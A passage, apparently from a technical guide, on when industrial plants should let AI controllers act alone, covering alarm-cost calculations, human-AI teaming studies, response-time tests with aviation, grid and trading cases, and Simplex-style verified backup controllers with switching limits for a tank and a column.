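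The 9% is also an average across strong and weak alarms. In 100,000 checks, the sensitive setting catches 4 more faults than the strict one and raises 899 more false alarms. Only 0.4% of these 903 extra alarms are real, which is below the cut-off, so the compressor should keep running when they occur.

The calculation changes if an operator judges each alarm before anything stops. Suppose the operator looks at the bearing's vibration and temperature, correctly dismisses 90% of false alarms, and wrongly dismisses 10% of real ones. (One in ten is also HSE's typical figure for operators failing to act when needed.) The expected costs per check are then:

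| AI setting | Automatic shutdown | Operator judges each alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | €2,100 | €1,300 |
| Strict | €700 | €1,500 |

The operator's judgement saves money when the alarm is on the sensitive setting but wastes it on the strict one, where about half the alarms are real and dismissing one is too risky. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) makes the general point that the best alarm setting for a detector alone is not the best for a detector and a person together. Engineers should therefore retune an alarm when they switch it from triggering automatic shutdown to alerting an operator, or the reverse.

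The figures in the operator's column hold only if false alarms don't make the operator less attentive and the bearing lasts while the operator checks it. If ten false alarms for every real one led the operator to dismiss more than about 18% of the real ones, automatic shutdown would be cheaper even on the sensitive setting.

### The 70% estimate

Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007 that, in general, automated aids do more harm than good when they are right less than about 70% of the time. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a US Federal Aviation Administration study of warnings for air traffic controllers, explains how they reached this figure. Wickens and Dixon scored each of 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit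 at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of a score. They estimated the crossing point at 65%, with a much wider interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies showed harm from automation, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, they could not have estimated a crossing point.

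This threshold would not apply to closed-loop control even if it were precise. The people in these studies could see all the raw data and ignore the aid when they disagreed with it, so they filtered out some of its mistakes. In closed loop, every mistake that passes the programmed limits reaches the equipment. An AI that moved the distillation column's steam valve every 15 minutes and was right 70% of the time would make about 29 bad moves a day.

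"Reliability" here also means the share of all cases that the aid got right, which depends on what counts as a case. The aviation administration's conflict detector scored above 65% when the researchers counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below 65% when they left those pairs out. A plant owner could similarly raise a compressor AI's score by running the check every minute instead of every hour. The AI would record sixty times as many correct "no fault" results without catching any more faults.

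### Does a person's approval help?

Plants often compromise by having an operator approve the actions an AI proposes. Experiments suggest that this often fails to combine the strengths of both. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

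On average, the human-AI combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI achieved alone.

One research team tested people and AI, separately and together, on two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, human approval is least useful where the AI outperforms people, and those are the decisions a plant owner would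 most like to delegate.

The overall loss is clearer in some periods than in others. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. But a newer analysis by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a similar pattern with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of results that also included the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

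Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that this split may not have caused the difference. AI agents did most of this second analysis, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Neither analysis is about control rooms, so the averages are a reason to test an approval step but can't be used to predict how it will perform.

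A short calculation shows why approval gets harder to justify as an AI improves. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show that a combination can beat both its members only if each can correct some of the other's errors. For an operator who approves an AI's moves, the total number of mistakes falls only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,w$$

where $e$ is the share of the AI's moves that are wrong, $c$ is the share of those that the operator corrects, and $w$ is the share of right moves that the operator replaces with wrong ones. Suppose the operator corrects half the AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the operator can spoil up to 2.6% of its good moves before approval does more harm than good. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, the limit is 0.05%, or one good move in 2,000.

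An approval step can be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, the measure used in many of the experiments, because letting a bad move through can do more harm than spoiling a good one. If it does 50 times as much harm, the limit in the second case rises from 0.05% to 2.5%.

The operator may also correct fewer mistakes as the AI gets better. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which people made less effort to correct the AI when it had a large advantage. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model. A better AI improves the joint result if people judge its ability accurately, but if they overrate it, they can withdraw so much effort that the joint result gets worse.

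### Overrides in warehouses and shops

Experiments usually last a few hours, but some warehouse workers overrule an algorithm every day. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers at the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm chooses the box for each order and how to fill it. The packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower.

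Some packers had information that the algorithm lacked and had a better solution. Others found the instructions too awkward to follow exactly, or preferred not to. The researchers then built a new version that predicted when packers would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages, and their average packing time fell by 4.5%. The overrides contained information that engineers could use to improve the algorithm, which is another reason for a plant to record why operators overrule an AI.

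Overrides are not always a sign of caution. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk about a field experiment in retail, reports that store managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. A poor override also does less harm in a warehouse or a shop than in a chemical plant, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an operator should overrule an AI on a column.

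Overriding the AI also removes evidence about how well it performs, because nobody sees what its own move would have done. Qi and Wang describe a theoretical study by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which, partly for this reason, people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

### What expected cost leaves out

The formula treats the error rates as known, but the rate of the most expensive error is usually the least certain. At one check an hour, 10,000 healthy checks take about 14 months and give a fair estimate of the compressor AI's false alarm rate. Real faults occur only about once every six weeks. If the AI has caught all six faults so far, its miss rate could still be as high as 39%, by the same kind of bound that applies to trouble-free operating hours. At that rate, the strict setting would cost about €4,100 per check instead of €700. The AI would have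 to catch 32 faults in a row to show with 95% confidence that it costs less than the operator, which would take more than three and a half years. The operator's miss rate is just as hard to measure, and plants may have even less data on it.

Comparing expected costs also means treating a one-in-1,000 chance of losing €10 billion the same as a certain loss of €10 million. A plant owner might survive losing €10 million but not €10 billion, and any price put on a death is hard to defend. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. One option is to rule out any arrangement whose worst outcome is unacceptable, then compare the expected costs of the rest. The Japanese plant-safety guideline similarly sets an AI's level by how bad a mistake could be, regardless of how rarely the AI makes one.

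Whether a decision can be undone matters too. Suppose the AI could slow the compressor instead of stopping it, at a cost of €10,000 if there is no fault, and that this would prevent half the damage from a real one. Slowing down would then pay once the probability of a fault passed 0.2%, and stopping only above about 3.7%, instead of 2%. A cheap, reversible action lets the AI respond earlier and makes the drastic one necessary less often. (The AI's own probabilities have to be accurate for this to work, which is doubtful when conditions change.)

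Operators also know things that no sensor reports. A technician may have told the operator that the vibration sensor is loose, or the operator may have heard the bearing grinding. Researchers call these "broken leg" cases, after the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts someone will go to the cinema but doesn't take into account that the person has just broken a leg. Average error rates understate the value of this knowledge because such cases are uncommon. A plant owner can still use much of it without requiring operators to approve every action, by letting them enter facts the AI lacks and overrule the AI when they know such a fact. Operators who overrule the AI only for a specific reason should also block few of its good actions.

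### Thresholds that change with the plant's state

A delegation threshold is the stated condition at which a decision passes from person to machine or back. The compressor needs more than one, because a needless shutdown costs less when a spare machine is ready and more when stopping would shut the whole plant. The error rates in this table are the same as before, and only the cost of a needless shutdown changes:

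| State | Cost of a needless shutdown | Stop above this fault probability | Sensitive AI, cost per check | Strict AI, cost per check | Operator, cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare compressor ready | €20,000 | 0.2% | €300 | €520 | €1,010 |
| Normal running | €200,000 | 2% | €2,100 | €700 | €1,100 |
| No spare; stopping shuts the plant | €2 million | 17% | €20,100 | €2,500 | €2,000 |

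The cheapest option is different in each state, although the AI's reliability is the same in every row. The sensitive AI should decide when there is a spare, the strict AI in normal running, and the operator when a shutdown would stop the whole plant.

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a similar result for aircraft. If an engine-failure alarm sounds during take-off, someone must decide whether to brake or continue, and above a certain speed it is too late to brake safely. Inagaki compared the expected losses and found that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make this decision. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below that speed, and the computer should decide close to it if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the situation.

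The best arrangement also depends on whether engineers give priority to speed or to operators' mental workload. Inagaki cites computer simulations of an emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant. The procedure finished soonest when the automation acted unless the operator vetoed it in time. Operators' mental workload was lowest when the automation acted and then informed them.

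Thresholds that vary can cause their own problems if control changes hands too often. Inagaki reports an experiment in which a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted people's performance. On the compressor, control would change hands a few times a year if the rule depended on an event everyone can see, such as the spare going out for maintenance, but it might change hands several times an hour if the rule depended on a fault probability that hovers around 2%.

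## Who should decide when a process is faster than a person?

Before comparing the consequences of mistakes, a plant owner has to check whether a person could act in time. If a compressor bearing fails before the operator has read the alarm, even excellent judgement can't help.

### The time test

The process safety time, $T$, is the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody does anything. A person can prevent the harm only if

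$$t_{\text{alarm}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{equipment}} < T$$

The first term is the delay before the alarm sounds, and the last is the time the equipment takes to respond.

Suppose the distillation column's steam valve sticks open and the liquid level starts to fall from 50%. The alarm sounds at 40%, and the heat exchanger runs dry at zero. The operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, four to diagnose the fault, one to decide and one to act. They then close a second valve in the steam line, which takes 30 seconds. An interlock closes the same valve if the level reaches 10%.

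| Level falls each minute by | Alarm sounds | Operator alone would stop the fall | Interlock alone would stop the fall | Exchanger would run dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 4 min | 11.5 min | 16.5 min | 20 min |
| 5 points | 2 min | 9.5 min | 8.5 min | 10 min |
| 10 points | 1 min | 8.5 min | 4.5 min | 5 min |

The operator passes the test in the first row and fails it in the last. In the middle row they pass by 30 seconds, but only if seven minutes is the longest they ever take to respond. If seven minutes is their average, they will often be late. Engineers should run the test using a slow response time from a busy night.

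A person's response time also depends on the automation they are used to. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, tested 20 students in a driving simulator with an alarm that signalled when to brake hard. They took 1.62 seconds to brake before they had the alarm and 1.29 seconds once they were used to it. When the alarm then failed to sound, they took 2.63 seconds. A plant owner who times operators only when the alarms work will underestimate how long they take to respond when an alarm fails.

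Automation that hides a fault, like an AI that keeps opening the steam valve further as the heat exchanger fouls, also uses up the time a person has to respond. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet in 1985. The autopilot held the aircraft steady by lowering the left wing, while the pilots concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled and dived, and he regained control at 9,500 feet.

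### Ten minutes and thirty minutes

Engineers rarely time people's responses to every alarm, so they use standard assumptions. In 2001, the American Center for Chemical Process Safety published *Layer of Protection Analysis*, a widely used guide to counting independent safeguards. It lets engineers assume that an operator with ten minutes and a simple, well-documented action to take fails one time in ten. The guide uses the same rate for an operator with 40 minutes, although it includes published figures as low as one in 100.

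In the slowest case of the column example, the operator has 15.5 minutes between the alarm and the last moment to act. The operator has 7.5 minutes in the middle case and 3.5 in the fastest, so only the slowest case meets the ten-minute allowance.

Nuclear designers usually allow operators more time to act. Under the 30-minute rule, which designers in Germany and Britain have used, automatic systems must keep a reactor safe for the first half hour of an accident without operator action. The EPR, a reactor of French and German design, allows operators 30 minutes for an action in the control room and an hour for one at the equipment itself. Operators may act sooner, but the safety case can't depend on their doing so. The rule also reduces the pressure on them to act before they understand what is happening. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling within about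 five minutes because a misleading level reading led them to think the reactor system held too much water.

Other processes allow far less time. The warning times for aircraft and cars in this table come from Inagaki:

| Event | Time available | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a high-voltage line | About 0.1 seconds | A relay and a circuit breaker |
| Engine failure close to take-off speed | 1–2 seconds | The pilot, following a rule set beforehand |
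| Imminent car collision | A few seconds after the warning | The driver or an automatic brake |
| Two aircraft on a collision course | 15–35 seconds after the warning | The pilots, following a computer's advice |
| Distillation column losing its liquid | 5–20 minutes in the example | The operator or an interlock |
| Nuclear reactor accident | 30 minutes before anyone has to act | Automatic systems, then operators |

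One plant can contain several of these timescales. A column may take ten minutes to run dry, while the flow through a compressor on the same site can reverse in well under a second. A plant owner therefore has to apply the test to each fault rather than once to the whole plant.

### The rejected take-off

Nobody suggests waiting for a person to handle the processes at the top of the table, and those at the bottom leave a person plenty of time to decide. The hard cases are in between, where a person might just be able to act in time. One is the decision to abandon a take-off, which Inagaki would give to the pilot or the computer depending on the aircraft's speed. His result depends on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere.

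Every take-off has a decision speed, called V1, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the runway. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should brake, and if it fails above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alarm, work out what has happened, decide and begin to slow down.

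Inagaki assumes the alarm can be false. The pilot may also hesitate when unsure or misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure. The harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation.

Who should decide depends on speed, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of alarms are false and the computer brakes at every alarm. The pilot hesitates after 5% of alarms and otherwise judges correctly.

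| Speed | Cost of braking needlessly | Cost of hesitating | Expected loss, computer | Expected loss, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Almost at V1 | 4 | 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A pilot who hesitates at low speed still has room to stop, so the pilot's ability to spot a false alarm matters more there. Close to V1, a pilot who hesitates may brake too late to stop on the runway. A pilot who never hesitated would do better than the computer in both cases, so the computer has an advantage near V1 only because a pilot might hesitate.

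Another option is to make the pilot less likely to hesitate. The usual display reads "Engine failure", which the pilot must interpret as "brake" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki showed that if the pilot always keeps authority, the display has to give the decision itself, "Go" or "Abort". But when he tested this with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority could move between pilot and computer.

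There are good reasons for the opposing view, that a person must always have final authority over automation. Computers fail, and operators have to watch any computer that can take control on its own while doing their other work. William Rouse, who helped develop the idea of adaptive automation, replied that the people who most need a computer's help have the least attention to spare to ask for it. *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (Inagaki, 1995) also rejects a fixed rule of human control for large, complex systems, after allowing for operators who distrust warnings or misunderstand the situation.

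These results are mathematical, so a plant owner can learn from them only what follows from the probabilities and costs put in. An engineer can estimate how quickly a column loses its liquid, but it is much harder to estimate how often an operator will hesitate during a fault nobody at the plant has seen before.

### A time-critical plant in the laboratory

Moray, Inagaki and Itoh tested the idea on people in *Adaptive automation, trust, and self-confidence in fault management of time-critical tasks* (2000). Participants controlled a simulated central heating system whose pipes could leak or burst. A computer diagnosed the faults and was right 100%, 90% or 70% of the time. Participants managed the faults themselves in manual mode, but in adaptive mode the computer could take over and act without approval, which is level 6 or higher on the ten-level scale.

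In one study, the computer's reliability strongly affected participants' trust in it but not their confidence in themselves. Participants had difficulty controlling the process only while also dealing with a fault. They could prevent unnecessary shutdowns, which is a good reason to involve a person when there is time. But the researchers concluded that automation must have the final authority when time is critical.

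Operators may not welcome an AI that acts without them. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) reports that participants' trust fell when the automation made a mistake, but also when they disagreed with it and it was right. When it took safety actions without letting them intervene, trust held up if it was 100% reliable and tended to fall if it was highly but not perfectly reliable. No industrial AI is perfectly reliable, so a plant owner who lets one act alone in an emergency should expect operators to lose some trust in it, even after correct actions. Itoh and colleagues suggest that operators will accept such a system more readily if they understand the situation it is responding to.

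### When is a veto real?

Letting the machine act unless a person objects looks like a fair compromise. But the veto window, $W$, has to be long enough for a person to use and short enough for the machine to act afterwards:

$$t_{\text{person}} < W < T - t_{\text{alarm}} - t_{\text{equipment}}$$

For the column's slowest fault, any veto window between 7 and 15.5 minutes works. For the middle fault, the window has to be between 7 and 7.5 minutes. For the fastest, no window works, because the operator needs 7 minutes and the machine can wait only 3.5. A plant owner could still put a veto button on the screen, but the operator would then be responsible for decisions they had no real chance to veto.

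Inagaki and colleagues simulated the same problem on a motorway. A car with automatic cruise control follows another at 100 km/h, and the car in front suddenly brakes hard. In the first design, the system only sounds an alarm. In the second, it also brakes hard if the driver hasn't responded within two seconds. In the third, it brakes hard immediately while telling the driver.

The simulated drivers became less attentive after a series of uneventful slowdowns and more attentive after an alarming one. The table gives the number of collisions in 5,000 runs when one earlier slowdown in ten had been alarming and drivers relaxed quickly:

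| Design | 80 metres behind | 50 metres behind |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Alarm, then brake after 2 seconds | 0 | 1,280 |
| Brake at once and tell the driver | 0 | 0 |

At 80 metres, the two-second window did not reduce the benefit of automatic braking, but at 50 metres it removed most of it. The drivers stopped paying attention altogether when none of the earlier slowdowns had been alarming. In that case, all 5,000 runs at 50 metres ended in a collision both with the alarm alone and with the two-second window, but none did when the car braked at once.

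The sudden change follows from the simulation's figures for speed and braking. If the driver does nothing, a car with a two-second window needs about 51 metres to avoid a collision. Shortening the window to one second would reduce this to about 40 metres and prevent the collisions at 50 metres. But even the most attentive simulated drivers took at least 1.35 seconds to brake, so none could have responded within one second. Inagaki and colleagues ask whether one second is long enough for a person to hear an alarm, understand it and act properly.

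These drivers were simulated using assumptions about attention, so the collision counts are weak evidence about real roads. An engineer can still compare the time available to act with the time a person needs to respond at any plant, because that comparison doesn't depend on those assumptions.

The third design, which Inagaki calls level 6.5, falls between levels 6 and 7 on the automation scale. The machine acts immediately and announces what it is doing. The driver loses the veto but is told why the car has braked. On a column, the equivalent would be a message naming the valve the AI is closing and the reading that caused it.

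People need time when a machine gives control back, too. Inagaki was testing a car's lane-keeping system near Tokyo when he heard a spoken message but didn't catch what it said. The system had calculated from his steering that he wasn't driving actively enough, and it was returning the steering to him. He expected the car to turn at the next bend, but it kept going straight and crossed the lane boundary. The situation wasn't urgent, so the system could have waited until he confirmed that he was steering.

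### Deciding in advance

If no veto window is long enough, people can still decide, but only before the fault. Inagaki argues that automation may take emergency action without waiting for an order if the operator approved that kind of action beforehand. He gives the example of an airliner that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot reacted at once to the ground warning with full thrust and a climb, but nobody retracted the speed brakes the crew had extended earlier. A pilot would hardly ever want full thrust and speed brakes together, so designers could have made the brakes retract automatically.

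Fusion research depends almost entirely on decisions made in advance. In a tokamak, magnetic coils hold a ring of extremely hot gas, called plasma, away from the walls. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) describes how researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used a neural network to control 19 coils on a tokamak called TCV. They trained it in a simulator, and on the real machine it issued commands 10,000 times a second without any human approval.

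Before each experiment, the researchers specified the plasma's shape, position and current, and designed the training to keep the controller away from conditions the machine couldn't tolerate. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over control at a set time. If the experiment went badly, it was over in seconds, and the researchers could study the recording before trying again. A chemical plant can't run in two-second trials, so the example is better evidence that delegating fast decisions can work than that it would be safe on a column.

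Later work moved from holding the plasma's shape to avoiding instabilities. In 2024, Seo and colleagues reported in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that a model on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego could forecast a disruptive instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A controller used the forecasts to adjust the heating and the plasma's shape. A warning of 300 milliseconds is useful to a controller, but a person would barely have begun to react in that time.

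### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 developed slowly at first, then quickly. According to an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, power and voltage began to oscillate about half an hour before the blackout. Control-room staff had time to respond, and their measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. The Spanish government's report adds that at 12.26 the grid operator tried to bring in another gas-fired plant, which needed about an hour and a half to start. Staff had noticed and diagnosed the problem and decided what to do, but the plant could not start in time.

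The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57. More power plants disconnected as the voltage rose, and each loss pushed it higher. By 12:33:24 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal had collapsed. Nobody could have diagnosed the problem and agreed on a response in those 27 seconds, so the outcome depended on settings and rules that people had chosen earlier.

Some of those rules did not suit this fault. Automatic systems disconnected customers as the frequency fell, which is the standard remedy when supply can't meet demand. But disconnecting customers also tends to raise voltage, which was already too high. Many solar and wind plants weren't required to adjust actively to changes in voltage. The Spanish report also found that some plants had disconnected when they should have stayed connected. AI played no part in either account of the blackout. Delegating in advance works only if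 somebody has foreseen the kind of fault that occurs, and this was the first known European blackout in which rising voltage drove the collapse.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had much longer to react on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When the market opened, that server began running an old, unused function that kept sending orders even after customers' orders had been filled. It made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes.

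Knight lost about $170,000 a second on average, so a person who took ten minutes to diagnose the fault would have cost the company about $100 million. The account where the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped trading when the account passed it, and its positions reached several billion dollars. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alarms and nobody acted on them.

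Knight's staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well. They had enough time to stop the system but no clear procedure for doing so, and they used the time to look for the cause. An automatic stop set at a $10 million loss would have halted trading after about a minute if the losses had built up evenly, without anyone having to find the cause first.

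### Does speed justify AI?

The time test shows only that a person can't do the job, not that the plant needs AI, because a fixed rule may be enough. The relay that disconnects a short-circuited power line acts in a fraction of a second by comparing measurements with fixed settings. The take-off rule is also fixed. Experts worked it out in advance so that pilots wouldn't have to weigh the alternatives on the runway.

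Fixed rules are usually easier to verify than learned controllers. An engineer can feed a relay the current of a simulated short circuit and measure how long it takes to trip, but nobody can test a learned controller on every combination of readings it might receive. Some AI systems are also slower than the people they would replace. One language-model agent took nearly seven minutes per decision in a simulated plant.

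Conventional controllers were already fast enough to run the TCV tokamak. Researchers used a neural network there to replace a set of separately designed control loops, so they could specify a new plasma shape without redesigning all of them. The case for AI is stronger in forecasting instabilities, because the warning signs are spread over many measurements and nobody has a simple formula for combining them.

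The Iberian blackout shows the limits of fixed rules. Each rule protected a particular power plant or dealt with a particular kind of fault, and together they failed to save the grid. A learned controller might have combined the signals better, but it would have had no record of a similar European blackout to learn from. Its response would have depended on whether engineers had thought to simulate one.

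For the column's fastest fault, the interlock compares one level with a set limit and stops the fall after 4.5 minutes. An AI might recognise the stuck valve after one minute and prevent a shutdown. To justify giving it that decision, engineers would have to show that it prevents more shutdowns than it causes by cutting the steam when nothing is wrong. The plant would still need the interlock for when the AI missed the fault.

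## How can limits, monitoring and fallback reduce the trust required?

An interlock that cuts off the steam at a fixed level works equally well however well the AI performs. Engineers can apply the same idea to running a plant by letting an unproven AI control the process, provided that a simple controller they have verified can always take over and bring the process back under control. Operators then depend on the AI to save steam but not to prevent an accident.

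In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha uses a sorting program to explain "using simplicity to control complexity". Suppose programmers have proved a slow program correct but haven't proved a fast one. The computer runs the fast program, checks that the list is in order, and uses the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. The list is always sorted correctly, and usually quickly. A valve command is harder to check, because often nobody knows which command is correct. Engineers can still check whether the process would be recoverable after the command, and reject the command if it would not.

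The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and performs best. The secondary one uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

### The Simplex design

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It has four parts:

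- The advanced controller, here the AI, runs the process most of the time. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- The backup is a simpler, verified controller that takes over when necessary.
- The recoverable states are the conditions from which the backup can keep the process within its limits from then on.
- The switching rule determines, at every check, whether the AI keeps control.

A process can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour, which no brakes can stop in time. The rule for switching to the fallback therefore has to act well before the limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to take the states from which the process can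 recover and subtract a margin for how far it could move before the next check.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose the level in a tank must stay below 10 metres. An AI sets the inlet valve and tries to keep the tank nearly full, so that the next process never runs short. The tank has a floor area of 100 square metres, and the inlet delivers at most 600 cubic metres an hour. If nothing flows out, the level can rise by up to 10 centimetres a minute. The backup only closes the inlet valve, which takes four minutes.

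Engineers can work out the switching level in three steps:

1. While the valve closes, the level rises by at most 4 × 10 = 40 centimetres. The backup can therefore prevent an overflow from any level up to 9.6 metres.
2. A computer checks the level once a minute, and another 10 centimetres could flow in between checks. That lowers the switching level to 9.5 metres.
3. The gauge may read up to 10 centimetres too low, which lowers it to 9.4 metres.

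In general, for a limit $H$, a maximum rate of rise $r$, a valve delay $t_v$, a time between checks $t_c$ and a gauge error $g$, the switching level is

$$h = H - r\,(t_v + t_c) - g = 10 - 0.1 \times (4 + 1) - 0.1 = 9.4 \text{ metres}$$

If these figures are right, the tank won't overflow however badly the AI chooses. A faster backup also lets the AI use more of the tank. If the valve closed in one minute instead of four, the switching level would be 9.7 metres, and the AI could use another 30 cubic metres.

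A more precise rule checks each command as well as the level. Suppose the gauge reads 9.5 metres and the valve is half open, which lets in half the maximum flow. If the AI keeps the valve half open, the level can reach at most 9.85 metres before the backup stops the flow, so the computer allows it. Opening the valve fully could take the level to 10.1 metres, so the computer rejects that command.

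The calculation is much harder for a distillation column, where recovery depends on several levels, temperatures and flows together. Engineers usually have to use a smaller region than the true one, so the backup takes over earlier than it needs to. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduced this problem on a mobile robot run by a learned controller. They calculated recoverable regions for several backups in advance, and the robot's computer chose among them as conditions changed. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average, and the robot stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults.

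*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks during operation that a safe sequence of commands is still available, so engineers don't have to verify the backup in advance. In one case study, this prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. But the checks have to finish in time, which Jäger and colleagues warn is hard to guarantee on small onboard computers.

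Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the advanced controller changes. After an AI update, the tank is as well protected against overflow as before, although the AI's operating record has to start again. They also warn that this kind of protection is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

### Limits on the AI's actions

Engineers can also restrict how far and how fast the AI may move a valve, as they did at Yokkaichi. Suppose the tank is steady at 8 metres, with the valve half open and 300 cubic metres an hour flowing out. The AI then wrongly tries to open the valve fully. The table gives the time before the level reaches 9.4 metres:

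| Limit on the AI | Outflow continues | Outflow stops at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Valve opens by at most 1 percentage point a minute | 53 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Valve never more than 60% open | 140 minutes | 23 minutes |

Either limit gives the operator more time to notice the mistake, but the tank could still overflow because its level also depends on the outflow, which the AI doesn't control. The limits can also restrict normal operation. If the next process suddenly needs 400 cubic metres an hour, an AI that can't open the valve beyond 60% can supply only 360.

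### Protections that fail together

The tank's switching rule depends on its gauge. If the gauge sticks at 9.3 metres, the computer will never switch to the backup. The tank therefore also needs an independent high-level switch with its own sensor, logic and valve.

Suppose the AI drives the tank to its switching level once a year, and the backup and the independent switch each fail on one demand in 100. If they fail independently, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years. If one in ten of the backup's failures also disables the switch, it overflows about once in 900 years.

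At Buncefield, all three high-level alarms depended on the gauge that stuck. The *Buncefield* report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators who investigated, describes how the same contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the independent switch. The contractor's staff never investigated why the gauge kept sticking, and they didn't know that the switch needed its padlock. Two devices with separate wiring can still fail together if the same people misunderstand both. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* cites a recommendation made after the accident that a high-integrity system should prevent tanks from overfilling.

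A backup can also fail along with the advanced controller if both run on the same computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. It doesn't protect against an operating system crash that also stops the backup or the switching rule. Sha and his colleagues therefore worked on putting the backup on a separate chip that doesn't depend on the operating system.

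Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can also change how a system behaves, so a backup designed for the original system may not work. On the tank, the valve might become stiff and take eight minutes to close instead of four, and in the worst case the level would then reach 10.4 metres. A test would reveal this only if it timed the valve closing, rather than just checking that it eventually closes.

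Inflow can change too. Shortly before the Buncefield explosion, the flow in the pipeline filling the tank rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors knowing. If the example tank's inflow rose from 600 to 900, the level could reach 10.25 metres even with a healthy valve. Engineers should calculate the switching level from the highest flow the pipe can deliver rather than the highest they expect. That would lower the switching level to 9.15 metres.

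### Why staff switch protection off

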